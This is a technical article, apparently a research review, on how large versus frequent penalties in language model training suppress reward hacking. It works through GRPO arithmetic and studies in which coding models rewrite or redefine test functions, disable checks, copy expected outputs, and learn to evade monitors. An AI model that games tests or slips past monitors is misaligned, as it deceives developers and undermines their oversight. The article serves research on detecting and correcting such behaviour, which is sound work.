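# Large One-Off Penalties and Repeated Mild Corrections in Language Model Training

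## What strong and mild corrections mean for a language model

When developers find a language model misbehaving, they usually train it further. They collect examples of the bad behavior, or let the model produce new ones, and adjust the model to make such output less likely. They can do this with a few strong corrections or many weak ones. The choice may affect whether the behavior disappears, whether the change carries over to situations outside the training data, and whether it lasts through later training. A penalty is a number in the training formula, and its effect depends on the formula's other terms.

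### How training changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training chatbots, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeated prediction produces a whole answer. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. For example, if a user asks for a Python function and the model has just written the keyword "def", it gives some probability to the name of the function the user wants and some to every other name. Each small change that training makes to the weights, called an update, shifts these probabilities.

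In reinforcement learning a score guides the update. The basic rule, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, is short:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × direction that makes the answer more likely

The advantage measures how much better or worse an answer scored than a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger change when the advantage is further from zero. The learning rate is a positive number that scales every update.

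Under this rule, an update on a bad answer lowers the probability of that answer's tokens after that prompt, whatever the reason for the bad score. Behavior on other prompts changes only because the model uses the same weights for all of them, so it is hard to predict how broadly a correction will affect the model's behavior.

### A coding model that rewrites its tests

A developer who trains a model to write programs cannot read every program, so the training rewards code that passes a set of automatic tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing the tests as a proxy for working code. A model can pass them without writing working code by rewriting the tests. Getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking.

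*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward hack exactly, using a small environment. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the checking code in another, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A hack is an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses harder programming problems in which the model can redefine the function that runs the tests. The model found this loophole during reinforcement learning, though nobody had prompted or trained it to do so beforehand.

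The behavior also occurs outside such training experiments. The evaluation group METR saw models raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, and the US standards agency NIST cites this observation in its guidance on evaluations. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark designed to make cheating easy, the commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code both explicitly hacked the reward.

A developer has to notice a hack to penalize it. A monitor is a classifier or a second model that flags suspected misbehavior during training. Wong and colleagues compare a small classifier that reads the coding model's internal activity with a larger language model that reads its answers and grades them for suspicious behavior. In the puzzle environment, every hack involves an edited file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it. Most real misbehavior doesn't leave such clear evidence,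 and monitors sometimes miss misbehavior or flag acceptable behavior.

### Four ways to apply negative feedback

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract reward whenever the monitor flags an answer. Wong and colleagues give a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so an undetected hack receives 3.5, the same as an honest solution. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem: 3 solve it, 4 rewrite the tests, and 9 fail but compile. The monitor flags only the 4 hacks. With a penalty of 1.5, each hack still receives 2.0, while the group average is about 1.4. Because hacks score above the average, their advantage is positive and the update makes hacking more likely despite the penalty. With a penalty of 3.0, each hack receives 0.5, the average is about 1.1, and the update makes hacking less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the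 algorithm in this experiment, compares answers within such groups and also divides by the spread of their rewards. This group normalization makes the size of the update depend less on the size of the penalty.

The current model has just written the 16 answers in this example, so training on them is on-policy. On-policy training can penalize only behavior that the model still produces. If none of the 16 answers touches the tests, there is nothing to penalize, so the pressure against hacks fades as they become rare, even if nobody changes the penalty.

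Another approach trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as worse, for instance the one that rewrites the tests. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, each measured against the probability that the original model gave it. The correction weakens as the gap grows. Lambert points out that DPO rewards only the gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as that of the worse answer falls further. The lost probability shifts to other outputs, possibly to behavior that neither answer contains. In the coding case, that could be a program that leaves the tests alone and just returns the outputs they expect.

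DPO usually trains on answers collected earlier, often from another model. The current model may no longer produce these answers, or may never have produced them, but training still pushes against them. Lambert suspects this mismatch is one reason DPO tends to do slightly worse than on-policy methods. In a review of experiments on forgetting, Lambert also reports that models lost less of their earlier ability with on-policy training than with imitation of supplied answers.

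Gradient ascent is the bluntest of the four. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error on a text, while gradient ascent raises it, making the text less probable. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) recommends it when a developer has only examples of what the model should stop writing, and reports that it takes about as much computation as normal fine-tuning. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because it works on the logarithm of the probability. On that scale, a cut from one in a thousand to one in a million counts as much as a cut from certainty to one in a thousand, so training can keep lowering the probability long after the text has become too rare to matter. The result is often a rapid loss of general usefulness, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls "catastrophic collapse" and proposes a bounded replacement to address.

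Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects a model without any penalty. The developer trains the model to imitate a good answer, in this case a program that solves the problem and leaves the tests untouched. Probabilities add up to one, so making the good answer more likely leaves less probability for all other answers, including hacks. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat SFT as a method for removing unwanted behavior, like reinforcement learning and gradient ascent. Their model had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong option. For SFT, they paired 1,000 such questions with honest reasoning and the right answer.

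SFT shows the model what to do instead, which a penalty alone does not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a wrong token loses probability, the other tokens gain it roughly in proportion to the probability they already have. A penalty for rewriting tests therefore helps most when honest programming is the model's next most likely course. If another trick is the next most likely, the penalty makes that trick more likely.

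### What "strong" can mean

Penalty size is how much reward one correction subtracts or, outside reinforcement learning, how heavily the training weights a bad answer. Khalifa and colleagues subtract 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from a reward of 1. Wong and colleagues set the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for passing the tests. These numbers are not directly comparable across experiments, because a penalty of 1 is severe when the reward for success is 1 and mild when that reward is 3.

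A higher learning rate also produces larger changes. For a single answer under the basic rule, doubling the learning rate doubles the update, just as doubling the advantage does. In a batch, however, the learning rate scales the updates toward honest solutions as well as those away from hacks, whereas the penalty size affects the flagged answers and the baseline that the other answers share. The result of an experiment that raises the learning rate should therefore not count as evidence about harsher penalties.

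Developers can also apply many updates to one example. Khalifa and colleagues trained on each of their SFT examples five times. In reinforcement learning, Lambert says one to four updates per batch of answers is common, and GRPO limits the effect of repeated updates. Once the probability of a penalized answer has dropped by a set fraction since the model wrote it, that answer stops contributing to updates until the next batch. Plain SFT and gradient ascent have no such limit.

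Many set-ups also subtract a term for drifting from the original model. This term limits strong corrections of every sort, so the same nominal penalty can move one model much further than another.

### What "frequent" can mean

More corrections can mean more examples (such as 1,000 different problems instead of 100), more updates through longer training, or a monitor that catches a larger share of the bad answers. From here on, "penalty frequency" means the share of bad answers that the monitor catches. A developer can change any of these three things without changing the others. For example, a monitor that catches half of all hacks has the same penalty frequency in a short run as in a long one, though the long run contains many more penalties.

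In ordinary training, a penalty on one answer is a small part of a single update. Wong and colleagues, for example, trained their coding model for 400 steps with 256 fresh answers at each step, a little over 100,000 answers in all, so each answer was one of 256 that contributed to its step. A true one-off penalty, meaning an update on one bad answer alone, is unusual, and few experiments come close to it.

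Penalty frequency is also hard to change in isolation. The usual way is to lower the score at which the monitor flags a program, which catches more hacks but also flags more honest programs. Wong and colleagues tried settings at which their classifier wrongly flagged 1, 5 or 10 percent of honest answers on a validation set. A model trained under the most sensitive setting receives more deserved penalties and more undeserved ones, so the result mixes the effects of both.

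Most studies vary only one of these quantities. Khalifa and colleagues change penalty size while a reliable check catches the hacks. Zhu and colleagues keep the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and change whether the model trains on its right answers, its wrong ones or both. The study by He and colleagues holds the prompts and the number of updates equal and changes the method. Wong and colleagues come closest to addressing the full question because they vary both penalty size and the monitor's sensitivity in the same task, though as separate settings. They also compute a combined measure, the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward early in training, but a rare heavy penalty and a common light one can have the same value on it. None of the four studies compares one large penalty with many small ones that add up to the same total.

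### Telling suppression from durable change

A model that has stopped rewriting tests during training may have changed a great deal or very little. Suppression means that a behavior appears less often under the conditions tested, whatever remains inside the model. Durable change means that the reduction persists in new situations and after further training. Five tests distinguish suppression from durable change.

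| Test | What it involves for the coding model |
|---|---|
| Same prompts | The programming problems used in the correction |
| New prompts | Unseen problems of the same kind, with the same way to cheat |
| New tasks | A different kind of programming job, where cheating takes another form |
| Further harmless training | Training on unrelated material, then a return to the original problems |
| Retraining on the bad behavior | Training on examples of rewritten tests, then a return to the original problems |

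A correction that works on new prompts may still fail on new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles and gave them problems from HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two standard sets of programming exercises. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. They had cheated on the puzzles by disabling the checking code, but on HumanEval they cheated by copying the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs. A correction that only taught a model to leave the checking file alone could therefore work on new puzzles and fail on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues count cheating only among answers that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass any doesn't appear honest.

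A low rate of cheating can also mislead, because a broken model does not cheat either. When He and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the smaller of their two models, the rate at which it followed planted hints fell from 71.9 to 0.6 percent, but its accuracy on the hinted questions also fell, from 9.7 to 0.7 percent. Every test of suppression also needs to measure how much of its ability the model has kept.

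In the tests that involve more training, He and colleagues train the corrected model on either 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning or a growing number of examples of the original misbehavior, then measure how much of the misbehavior returns, which is called reactivation. Harmless training is common in practice because companies and users keep adapting models after release, and a behavior that returns after it was still easy to bring back. Retraining on the misbehavior is a harsher test and harder to interpret, because enough examples of cheating can teach a model to cheat even if it never did before. The eventual return therefore proves little, and the number of examples it takes is more useful. He and colleagues found that a low rate of misbehavior right after the correction did not guarantee a slow return.

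## The arithmetic of one large penalty and ten small ones

A penalty of 10 and ten penalties of 1 reduce the total reward by the same amount. If the ten small penalties concern the same answer and fall in one batch, they also have the same effect as the large one under the basic update rule, because the training code computes all ten changes from the same weights and adds them. If they are spread over ten updates, each one acts on a model that the earlier ones have already changed, so their combined effect differs from that of the large penalty. The difference is easy to calculate for a model with a single choice to make.

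### One choice among three answers

Suppose a model answers a programming problem in one of three ways. It rewrites the tests with probability 0.6, solves the problem honestly with probability 0.3 and gives up with probability 0.1. Each answer has a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all three. In this toy version, training can adjust each logit directly, whereas in a real model the logits depend on shared weights.

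Penalizing the bad answer b with a step of size s changes the logits as follows:

logit of the bad answer: falls by s × (1 − p_b)

logit of each other answer v: rises by s × p_v

Here p_b and p_v are the current probabilities, and s is the learning rate times the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.5, a penalty of 10 gives s = 5 and a penalty of 1 gives s = 0.5.

When the total step is very small, splitting it makes almost no difference. One step of 0.1 lowers the probability of rewriting the tests from 0.6 to 0.584, and so do ten steps of 0.01. The two are equal "to first order", meaning that the gap between them shrinks with the square of the total step, much faster than the effect itself.

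A total step of 5 is far outside that range. Taken all at once, it lowers the bad answer's logit by 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and raises the logits for the honest answer and giving up by 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each old probability by e raised to its logit change gives 0.081 for the bad answer, 1.345 for the honest one and 0.165 for giving up, which add up to 1.591. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10.

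Suppose we now take ten steps of 0.5 on a stored copy of the bad answer. The first step lowers its logit by only 0.2 and reduces its probability to 0.52. The second step therefore lowers the logit by 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. The factor 1 − p_b grows as the bad answer becomes rarer, and by the tenth step it is almost 1. Over the ten steps the logit falls by 3.9, nearly twice as far as in the single large step, and the bad answer's probability ends at about 0.001.

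On-policy corrections weaken as the bad answer becomes rare because, averaged over many sampled answers, each step is proportional to that answer's probability, p_b. For training on wrong answers alone, Zhu and colleagues show that the wrong token's logit falls in proportion to p_b × (1 − p_b), while the logit of each other token v rises in proportion to p_b × p_v. Ten such steps, each nominally 0.5, leave the bad answer with a probability of 0.19.

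| Corrections so far | Bad answer, stored copy | Bad answer, on-policy | Size of the latest on-policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | – |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.552 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.502 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 0.450 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.353 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.310 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.022 | 0.272 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.240 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.212 | 0.12 |
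| 10 | 0.001 | 0.189 | 0.11 |

The on-policy steps add up to 1.95 rather than 5 because the bad answer becomes less likely with each step, so later penalties have less effect. For a fair comparison, the single large step should have the same weighting, which reduces it from 5 to 5 × 0.6 = 3. It then leaves the bad answer at 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 reached with ten small steps. Ten small penalties are therefore clearly more effective on a stored answer, but one large penalty is slightly more effective on-policy because all of it is applied before the bad answer starts to become less likely.

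Each further step of 0.5 on the stored answer cuts its remaining probability by a little over 60 percent. This continues indefinitely unless the developer uses a bounded loss, whereas on-policy corrections taper off without one.

In both cases, most of the lost probability goes to the second most likely answer. After ten steps on the stored answer, the honest solution has a probability of 0.98. Giving up has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02, even though its logit rose at every step, because the honest solution's logit rose faster. This is an instance of the squeezing effect.

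A very strong habit is hard to change with either one large penalty or ten small ones. If the model rewrites the tests with probability 0.99, the factor 1 − p_b is 0.01, and a step of 5 lowers the probability only to about 0.989. Zhu and colleagues consider this factor an advantage because wrong answers also contain ordinary grammar and correct reasoning, which training should preserve. But it hinders a developer trying to remove an established habit, and the early penalties seem to do nothing.

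### Dividing by the spread of the group

These calculations assume that a penalty ten times as large produces a step ten times as large. Group normalization removes that proportionality. The formula in GRPO is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

*Part I* (2025), which examines reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, traces the formula to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. A penalty moves the rewards for cheating answers away from the mean, but it also widens the spread, so dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the added distance.

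Suppose two answers in a group of four pass the tests honestly and two cheat. All four would earn the same reward, but the monitor catches both cheats and subtracts a penalty P from each. Every reward is then P/2 away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also P/2, so the honest answers get an advantage of +1 and the cheats get −1, whether P is 0.3 or 300. This always happens when a group has only two answers with different rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

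If one answer cheats and the other three fail with a reward of 0, the penalty's effect depends only on whether it is below, equal to or above the reward for cheating. If cheating earns 3 before the penalty, a penalty of 0.5 leaves the cheating answer with a reward of 2.5 and an advantage of +1.73. A penalty of 2.9 leaves it with a reward of only 0.1, but its advantage is still +1.73, so training encourages cheating as strongly as it would with no penalty. At exactly 3, all four rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. Above 3, the advantage is −1.73 however large the penalty is, and training discourages cheating.

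The same arithmetic can make a trivial penalty severe. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to zoom in on details of very large images, proves that if all N answers in a group are correct and one of them pays an extra cost, that answer's advantage is −√(N − 1), whatever the cost. With 12 answers this is −3.32, whereas a wrong answer in a group that is half right gets −1. A tiny charge for one extra zoom can thus weigh more than getting the question wrong. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which shrinks these figures slightly, here to −3.18.)

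Groups in which every attempt fails have the same problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that minor terms, such as a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action, can dominate the advantages in these groups because nothing else separates the attempts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that normalization also turns very small differences between noisy scores into advantages of ordinary size, and that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. If a developer sets the penalty by a monitor's graded suspicion score, then among equally rewarded honest programs, the one that looks slightly more suspicious should likewise get a full-sized correction.

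Penalty size again has some effect when a group contains more than two levels of reward. The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer at four penalties, using the earlier example of 16 answers (3 honest solutions, 4 hacks and 9 failures that compile). Wong and colleagues tried the first three penalties.

| Penalty | Rewrites the tests | Honest solution | Fails but compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
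| 1.5 | +0.48 | +1.76 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −0.48 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| 6 | −1.42 | +1.61 | +0.09 |
| 30 | −1.72 | +0.76 | +0.51 |

Doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 triples the pressure against the hack. Raising it from 6 to 30 adds only a fifth, and no penalty can push the advantage below −1.73. The other two columns show that as the hacks' low rewards widen the spread, the difference between solving the problem and failing it becomes small by comparison. At a penalty of 30, training encourages a failed program two-thirds as strongly as a correct one, so the model still learns not to rewrite the tests but learns much less about how to pass them.

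Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* subtracts the group mean without dividing. Its stated reasons are that dividing gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight and makes wrong answers grow longer during training. Leaving out the division also preserves the size of a penalty, though the tutorial doesn't give this as a reason. In the group of two honest answers and two cheats, a penalty of 3 gives each cheat −1.5, and a penalty of 30 gives each −15.

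Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in *When Should a VLM Look?*, where they give an image-reading model a small penalty for each unnecessary look at part of a picture. They divide the reward for correctness by its spread but only center the penalty. They prove that in a group where every answer is right and the answers differ only in the number of unnecessary looks, full normalization makes the advantages independent of the penalty's size, while centering keeps them proportional to it. One line of code can therefore make two experiments with a reported "penalty of 3" apply quite different corrections.

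### Rare and heavy against certain and light

A developer can also trade penalty size against penalty frequency. A monitor that catches 10 percent of cheats and subtracts 30 from the reward for each one lowers the average reward for cheating by 3, the same as a monitor that catches every cheat and subtracts 3. If the baseline is fixed and the steps are small, the two give the same update on average. The rare penalty is much noisier, since 90 percent of cheats receive no penalty and the rest lose 30.

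Averages like these have some predictive value. Wong and colleagues calculate that against a monitor that is 90 percent accurate and errs at random, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Their trained models perform in line with such estimates.

Group normalization breaks the equality. Suppose all 16 answers in a group cheat and the monitor catches one. The caught answer gets an advantage of −√15, or −3.87, and the other 15 get +0.26 each. A penalty of 3,000 would give the same advantages. They sum to zero, so the group puts no net pressure on the model against cheating. The update encourages the 15 uncaught answers and discourages whatever was peculiar to the caught one, which teaches the model nothing useful if the monitor catches cheats at random. In nearly a fifth of groups where every answer cheats, the monitor catches nobody and the model learns nothing.

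Even perfect detection does not help with this group. If the monitor catches all 16 cheats and subtracts 3 from each, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Neither policy can work until the group includes some answers that don't cheat.

The two policies differ once a group contains both cheating and honest answers. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cheat and 8 solve the problem, with equal rewards before the penalty. If the monitor catches every cheat, each one gets −1, for a total of −8. If it catches each cheat with a probability of 10 percent, there is a 43 percent chance that it catches none, which leaves the group with no signal, and a 38 percent chance that it catches exactly one. In that case the caught cheat gets −3.87, but the other seven each get +0.26, as do the honest answers, so the cheats' total is about −2.1. Averaged over all numbers of catches, the total is −1.4,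 roughly a sixth of the total under certain detection with the same expected penalty. Raising the penalty from 30 to 300 doesn't help, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the increase.

With centering alone, the equality returns, and the eight cheats get a total advantage of −12 under certain detection and an average total of −12 under rare detection. The noise also returns. When the monitor catches a single cheat at a penalty of 30, that cheat's advantage is −28.1 and the other 15 answers get +1.9 each.

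This makes the case for frequent mild penalties stronger in GRPO than in reinforcement learning generally. Group normalization limits how much one answer can lose and divides an equal total gain among the rest, so making the penalty more severe cannot make up for missed cheats.

### Clipping, Adam and learned baselines

Three other common parts of training also weaken the link between the size of a penalty and the size of its effect. One is clipping, the limit that GRPO and the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) place on repeated updates within a batch. Zhu and colleagues note that clipping limits how far an update goes but doesn't change its direction. It affects repeated small steps more than a single large one. In the three-answer example, a limit of a 20 percent fall takes effect once the bad answer's probability drops below 0.48. Small steps of 0.5 within one batch pass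 that point on the second step and stop, with the probability still above 0.4. One step of 5 lowers it to 0.05, because the code checks the limit before the step, when the probability has not yet moved.

Gradient clipping is a separate safeguard against large steps. The gradient is the direction and size of the change computed from a batch, and many training programs scale it down whenever its length exceeds a cap. Suppose the cap is 1, one heavy penalty contributes a gradient of length 10, and the rest of the batch contributes a gradient of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After scaling, the penalty's part has a length of just under 1 and the rest has a length of about 0.1. Making the penalty ten times heavier would hardly strengthen the correction, but it would shrink the rest to about 0.01, and the model would lose most of what it would have learned from the other answers.

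The optimizer turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent, the size of a change is proportional to the size of the gradient, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains. In Adam, a widely used alternative, the size of a change roughly matches the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by 10 makes both the first average and that square root 10 times larger, so the factor cancels, as *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) showed.

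Adam cancels a scaling factor only if all gradients share it. If a run consisted only of penalties, multiplying them all by 10 from the start would change almost nothing. But Adam does not undo the relative weights of examples within a batch, as *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out for data on different scales. A heavier penalty on hacks alone therefore still pushes the update further away from hacking, and the rest of the batch influences it less.

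The effect of raising a penalty also changes over time. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for a steady gradient that suddenly grows by a constant factor mid-run. With Adam's original default settings, and after a long period of steady gradients, a tenfold increase makes the next update only 1.8 times as large as it would have been. The ratio rises to about 5 over the next ten to twenty updates as the average of the gradients catches up, then falls to 3.1 after a hundred updates and 1.25 after a thousand as the average of the squared gradients catches up. A developer who raises the penalty partway through training therefore gets a temporary burst of stronger correction, after which the correction returns close to its old strength.

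Adam limits how far a one-off penalty can move a weight. Kingma and Ba consider a weight whose gradient has been zero at every step until now, the case in which Adam takes its largest possible step. At the default settings that step is 3.2 times the learning rate, however large the gradient. The running average of gradients then keeps the weight moving for a while, and if no other gradient arrives, the total movement late in a run is about 32 times the learning rate. Ten equal gradients in a row move the same weight by a little over 110 times the learning rate. So in this idealized case ten small penalties have about three and a half times the effect of one large penalty, and making the large one larger does not change that. Weights in a real model constantly receive gradients from other examples, which makes the contrast less extreme.

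PPO's baseline is a learned value function, usually a second network, that predicts the reward from the text so far. The advantage depends on how the actual reward compares with that prediction, so a penalty stops having an effect once the value function has learned to predict it. If a model cheats on every problem and always receives 3.5 − 30 = −26.5, the prediction settles at −26.5 and the advantage goes to zero, as it does in a GRPO group where the monitor catches every sample. If the monitor catches only 10 percent of the cheats, the prediction settles at 0.5. A caught cheat then gets an advantage of −27 and an uncaught one gets +3, so here too training reinforces the cheats that the monitor misses. Unlike group normalization, this baseline does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so an unexpected penalty keeps its full size. The predicted reward also drops at the token where the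 program starts to redefine the tests, so most of the correction falls there instead of on the honest code before it.

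## Varying penalty size and detection in a coding task

Calculations for small groups predict which penalties should stop a model from rewriting its tests, but they assume a fixed monitor and cover at most a handful of updates. In a November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues tested penalty size and detection over whole training runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion weights, for 400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. The model wrote its programs without first reasoning in text, so the monitors could use only the answer and the model's internal activity.

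They ran every setting ten times with different random seeds, which mainly change the order of the problems. Repetition matters because a run tends to end up with either very few hacks or many. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier blog post by the same researchers, used three runs of 200 steps per setting. Most of its runs with a monitor either stayed almost free of hacks or jumped to a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent. The main result in the 2026 paper is therefore the number of runs that hacked. A run counts as hacking if hacks come to outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers drops below half of the original model's.

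### The loophole and the monitors

The training set consists of 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. Before training, the model solved them in 20 percent of attempts. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, and the model can cheat by defining its own function with that name. The prompt doesn't mention this loophole, and in the 2025 experiments the untrained model tried it in only 0.09 percent of answers. But in the 2026 experiment, all ten runs without a monitor learned to use it. When testing a trained model, the researchers give the function other names, so that the model can't cheat just by memorizing a name, and they measure coding ability with the loophole closed.

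They used two real monitors, a probe and a judge. The probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and they trained it on examples of deceptive answers from other tasks. The judge is Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which grades answers using a prompt that doesn't mention this loophole. In the standard setting, a flagged answer loses 3.0, the same amount it gains for passing the tests.

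In the standard setting, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Training with the probe made it slightly worse at programming than the original model, and training with the judge made it only slightly better. In many runs the model learned to escape detection, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its later accuracy.

### What the experiment varied

Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 1.5, 3 or 6 points, where 3 is the standard weight. They also varied the threshold above which the monitor's score counts as a detection, and the form of the intervention. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from every flagged answer. A graded penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the monitor's score, so even an answer with a low score loses something. A third form subtracts nothing and drops flagged answers from the update.

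On held-out programming problems, the probe caught 13 percent of hacks at its strictest threshold and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of other answers. At the standard threshold, it caught 51 percent and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent. At the most sensitive threshold, it caught 88 percent and wrongly flagged 39.7 percent.

To put all these settings on one scale, the researchers define monitor reward dominance:

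monitor reward dominance = average of (size of the penalty ÷ rest of the reward), over the first 20 steps

Apart from the penalty, an answer receives reward for compiling and for passing the tests. If the monitor flags a tenth of the answers and subtracts 3 from each flagged answer, the average penalty is 0.3. With a fifth of the answers correct, the rest of the reward averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward is about 0.27. Flagging a twentieth of the answers and subtracting 6 gives the same ratio.

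Hacks are still very rare in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties that enter this measure fall on honest answers. The measure therefore captures how much the monitor disturbs ordinary training. It can still predict suppression, because a heavier weight or a lower threshold raises the pressure on both honest answers and later hacks. But a monitor that flagged every hack and nothing else would have a dominance near zero, however heavy its penalty.

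### Light penalties did not stop the hack

Runs with higher dominance hacked less often. The correlation across monitor settings was −0.65, so dominance accounts for a little over 40 percent of the variation between settings. Wong and colleagues plot the hacking rates for individual weights and thresholds without giving exact figures, but they report that heavier penalties and more sensitive thresholds each suppressed hacking more. Light or rarely triggered penalties did not reduce hacking. In those runs the model had no need to evade detection first, because hacking still brought enough reward despite the penalties.

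The effects of penalizing hacks are easiest to see with simulated monitors. The researchers made these by randomly reversing some of the true labels, so that the monitors were 90, 70 or 50 percent accurate. Because the errors follow no pattern, a model cannot learn to exploit them. The 90 and 70 percent versions did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacks and at preserving what the model learned about programming. So a monitor that misses a random tenth of hacks differs greatly from one that misses the same tenth every time, even though both penalize hacks equally often at the start, because the model can shift toward the answers that the second monitor never penalizes.

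With the 90 percent monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, another 3 in the roughly 35 percent of cases in which it is right, and loses 3 in the 10 percent of cases in which the monitor is wrong. That makes 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, so trying pays better. In general, honest attempts earn more on average if

penalty × (catch rate − false-alarm rate) > 3 × (1 − solve rate)

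At a solve rate of 35 percent, the right-hand side is 1.95. A penalty of 1.5 can't reach that even with perfect detection, which is enough to explain why the lightest setting fails. The table applies the same calculation to the probe, using its rates on held-out problems.

| Penalty | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
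| 1.5 | 51% | 9.6% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 51% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.8% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Hacking earns more reward than trying in every row except the one with the doubled penalty. Catching 88 percent of hacks instead of 51 percent narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the more sensitive monitor also lowers the reward for honest programs much more. On these figures, trying earns more than hacking once the penalty exceeds 4.7 at the standard threshold, 4.0 at the most sensitive one, and 16 at the strictest.

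This calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes that catch rates stay where they were before training, and it ignores group normalization, which reduces the effect of a heavy penalty that is rarely applied. It also compares hacking with the average honest attempt, but on a problem the model cannot solve, the alternative to hacking is failing. A program that compiles and fails earns 0.5 if the monitor does not flag it, less than the average of 0.8 for hacking under the 90 percent monitor. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which this difference was decisive. The simulated monitor missed a few hacks at around step 50, and by step 100 hacks made up about 20 percent of all answers. By the post's calculation, a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, well below that for failing, but the larger penalty would also have applied to every honest answer that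 the monitor flagged by mistake.

A result from the same post fits this calculation less well. With the 70 percent monitor, hacking should earn about 1.4 on average and trying about 0.65. But the only penalized run in which hacking passed 20 percent used the 90 percent monitor. This may be chance, since each setting had only three runs of 200 steps. Average rewards also can't predict whether a model will happen upon enough unpunished hacks early on for hacking to become a habit.

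### The same test with a more accurate monitor

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a graded penalty over a wider range. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem and could not edit the tests, so it cheated mainly by printing the expected outputs. It rarely did this unless the prompt permitted shortcuts, so the experiment tests the suppression of a behavior that the prompt invited. Passing the visible tests earned a reward of 1, and the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, determined what fraction of the full penalty applied. Some training problems had incorrect tests that the model could pass only by cheating.

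| Full penalty | Cheats among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

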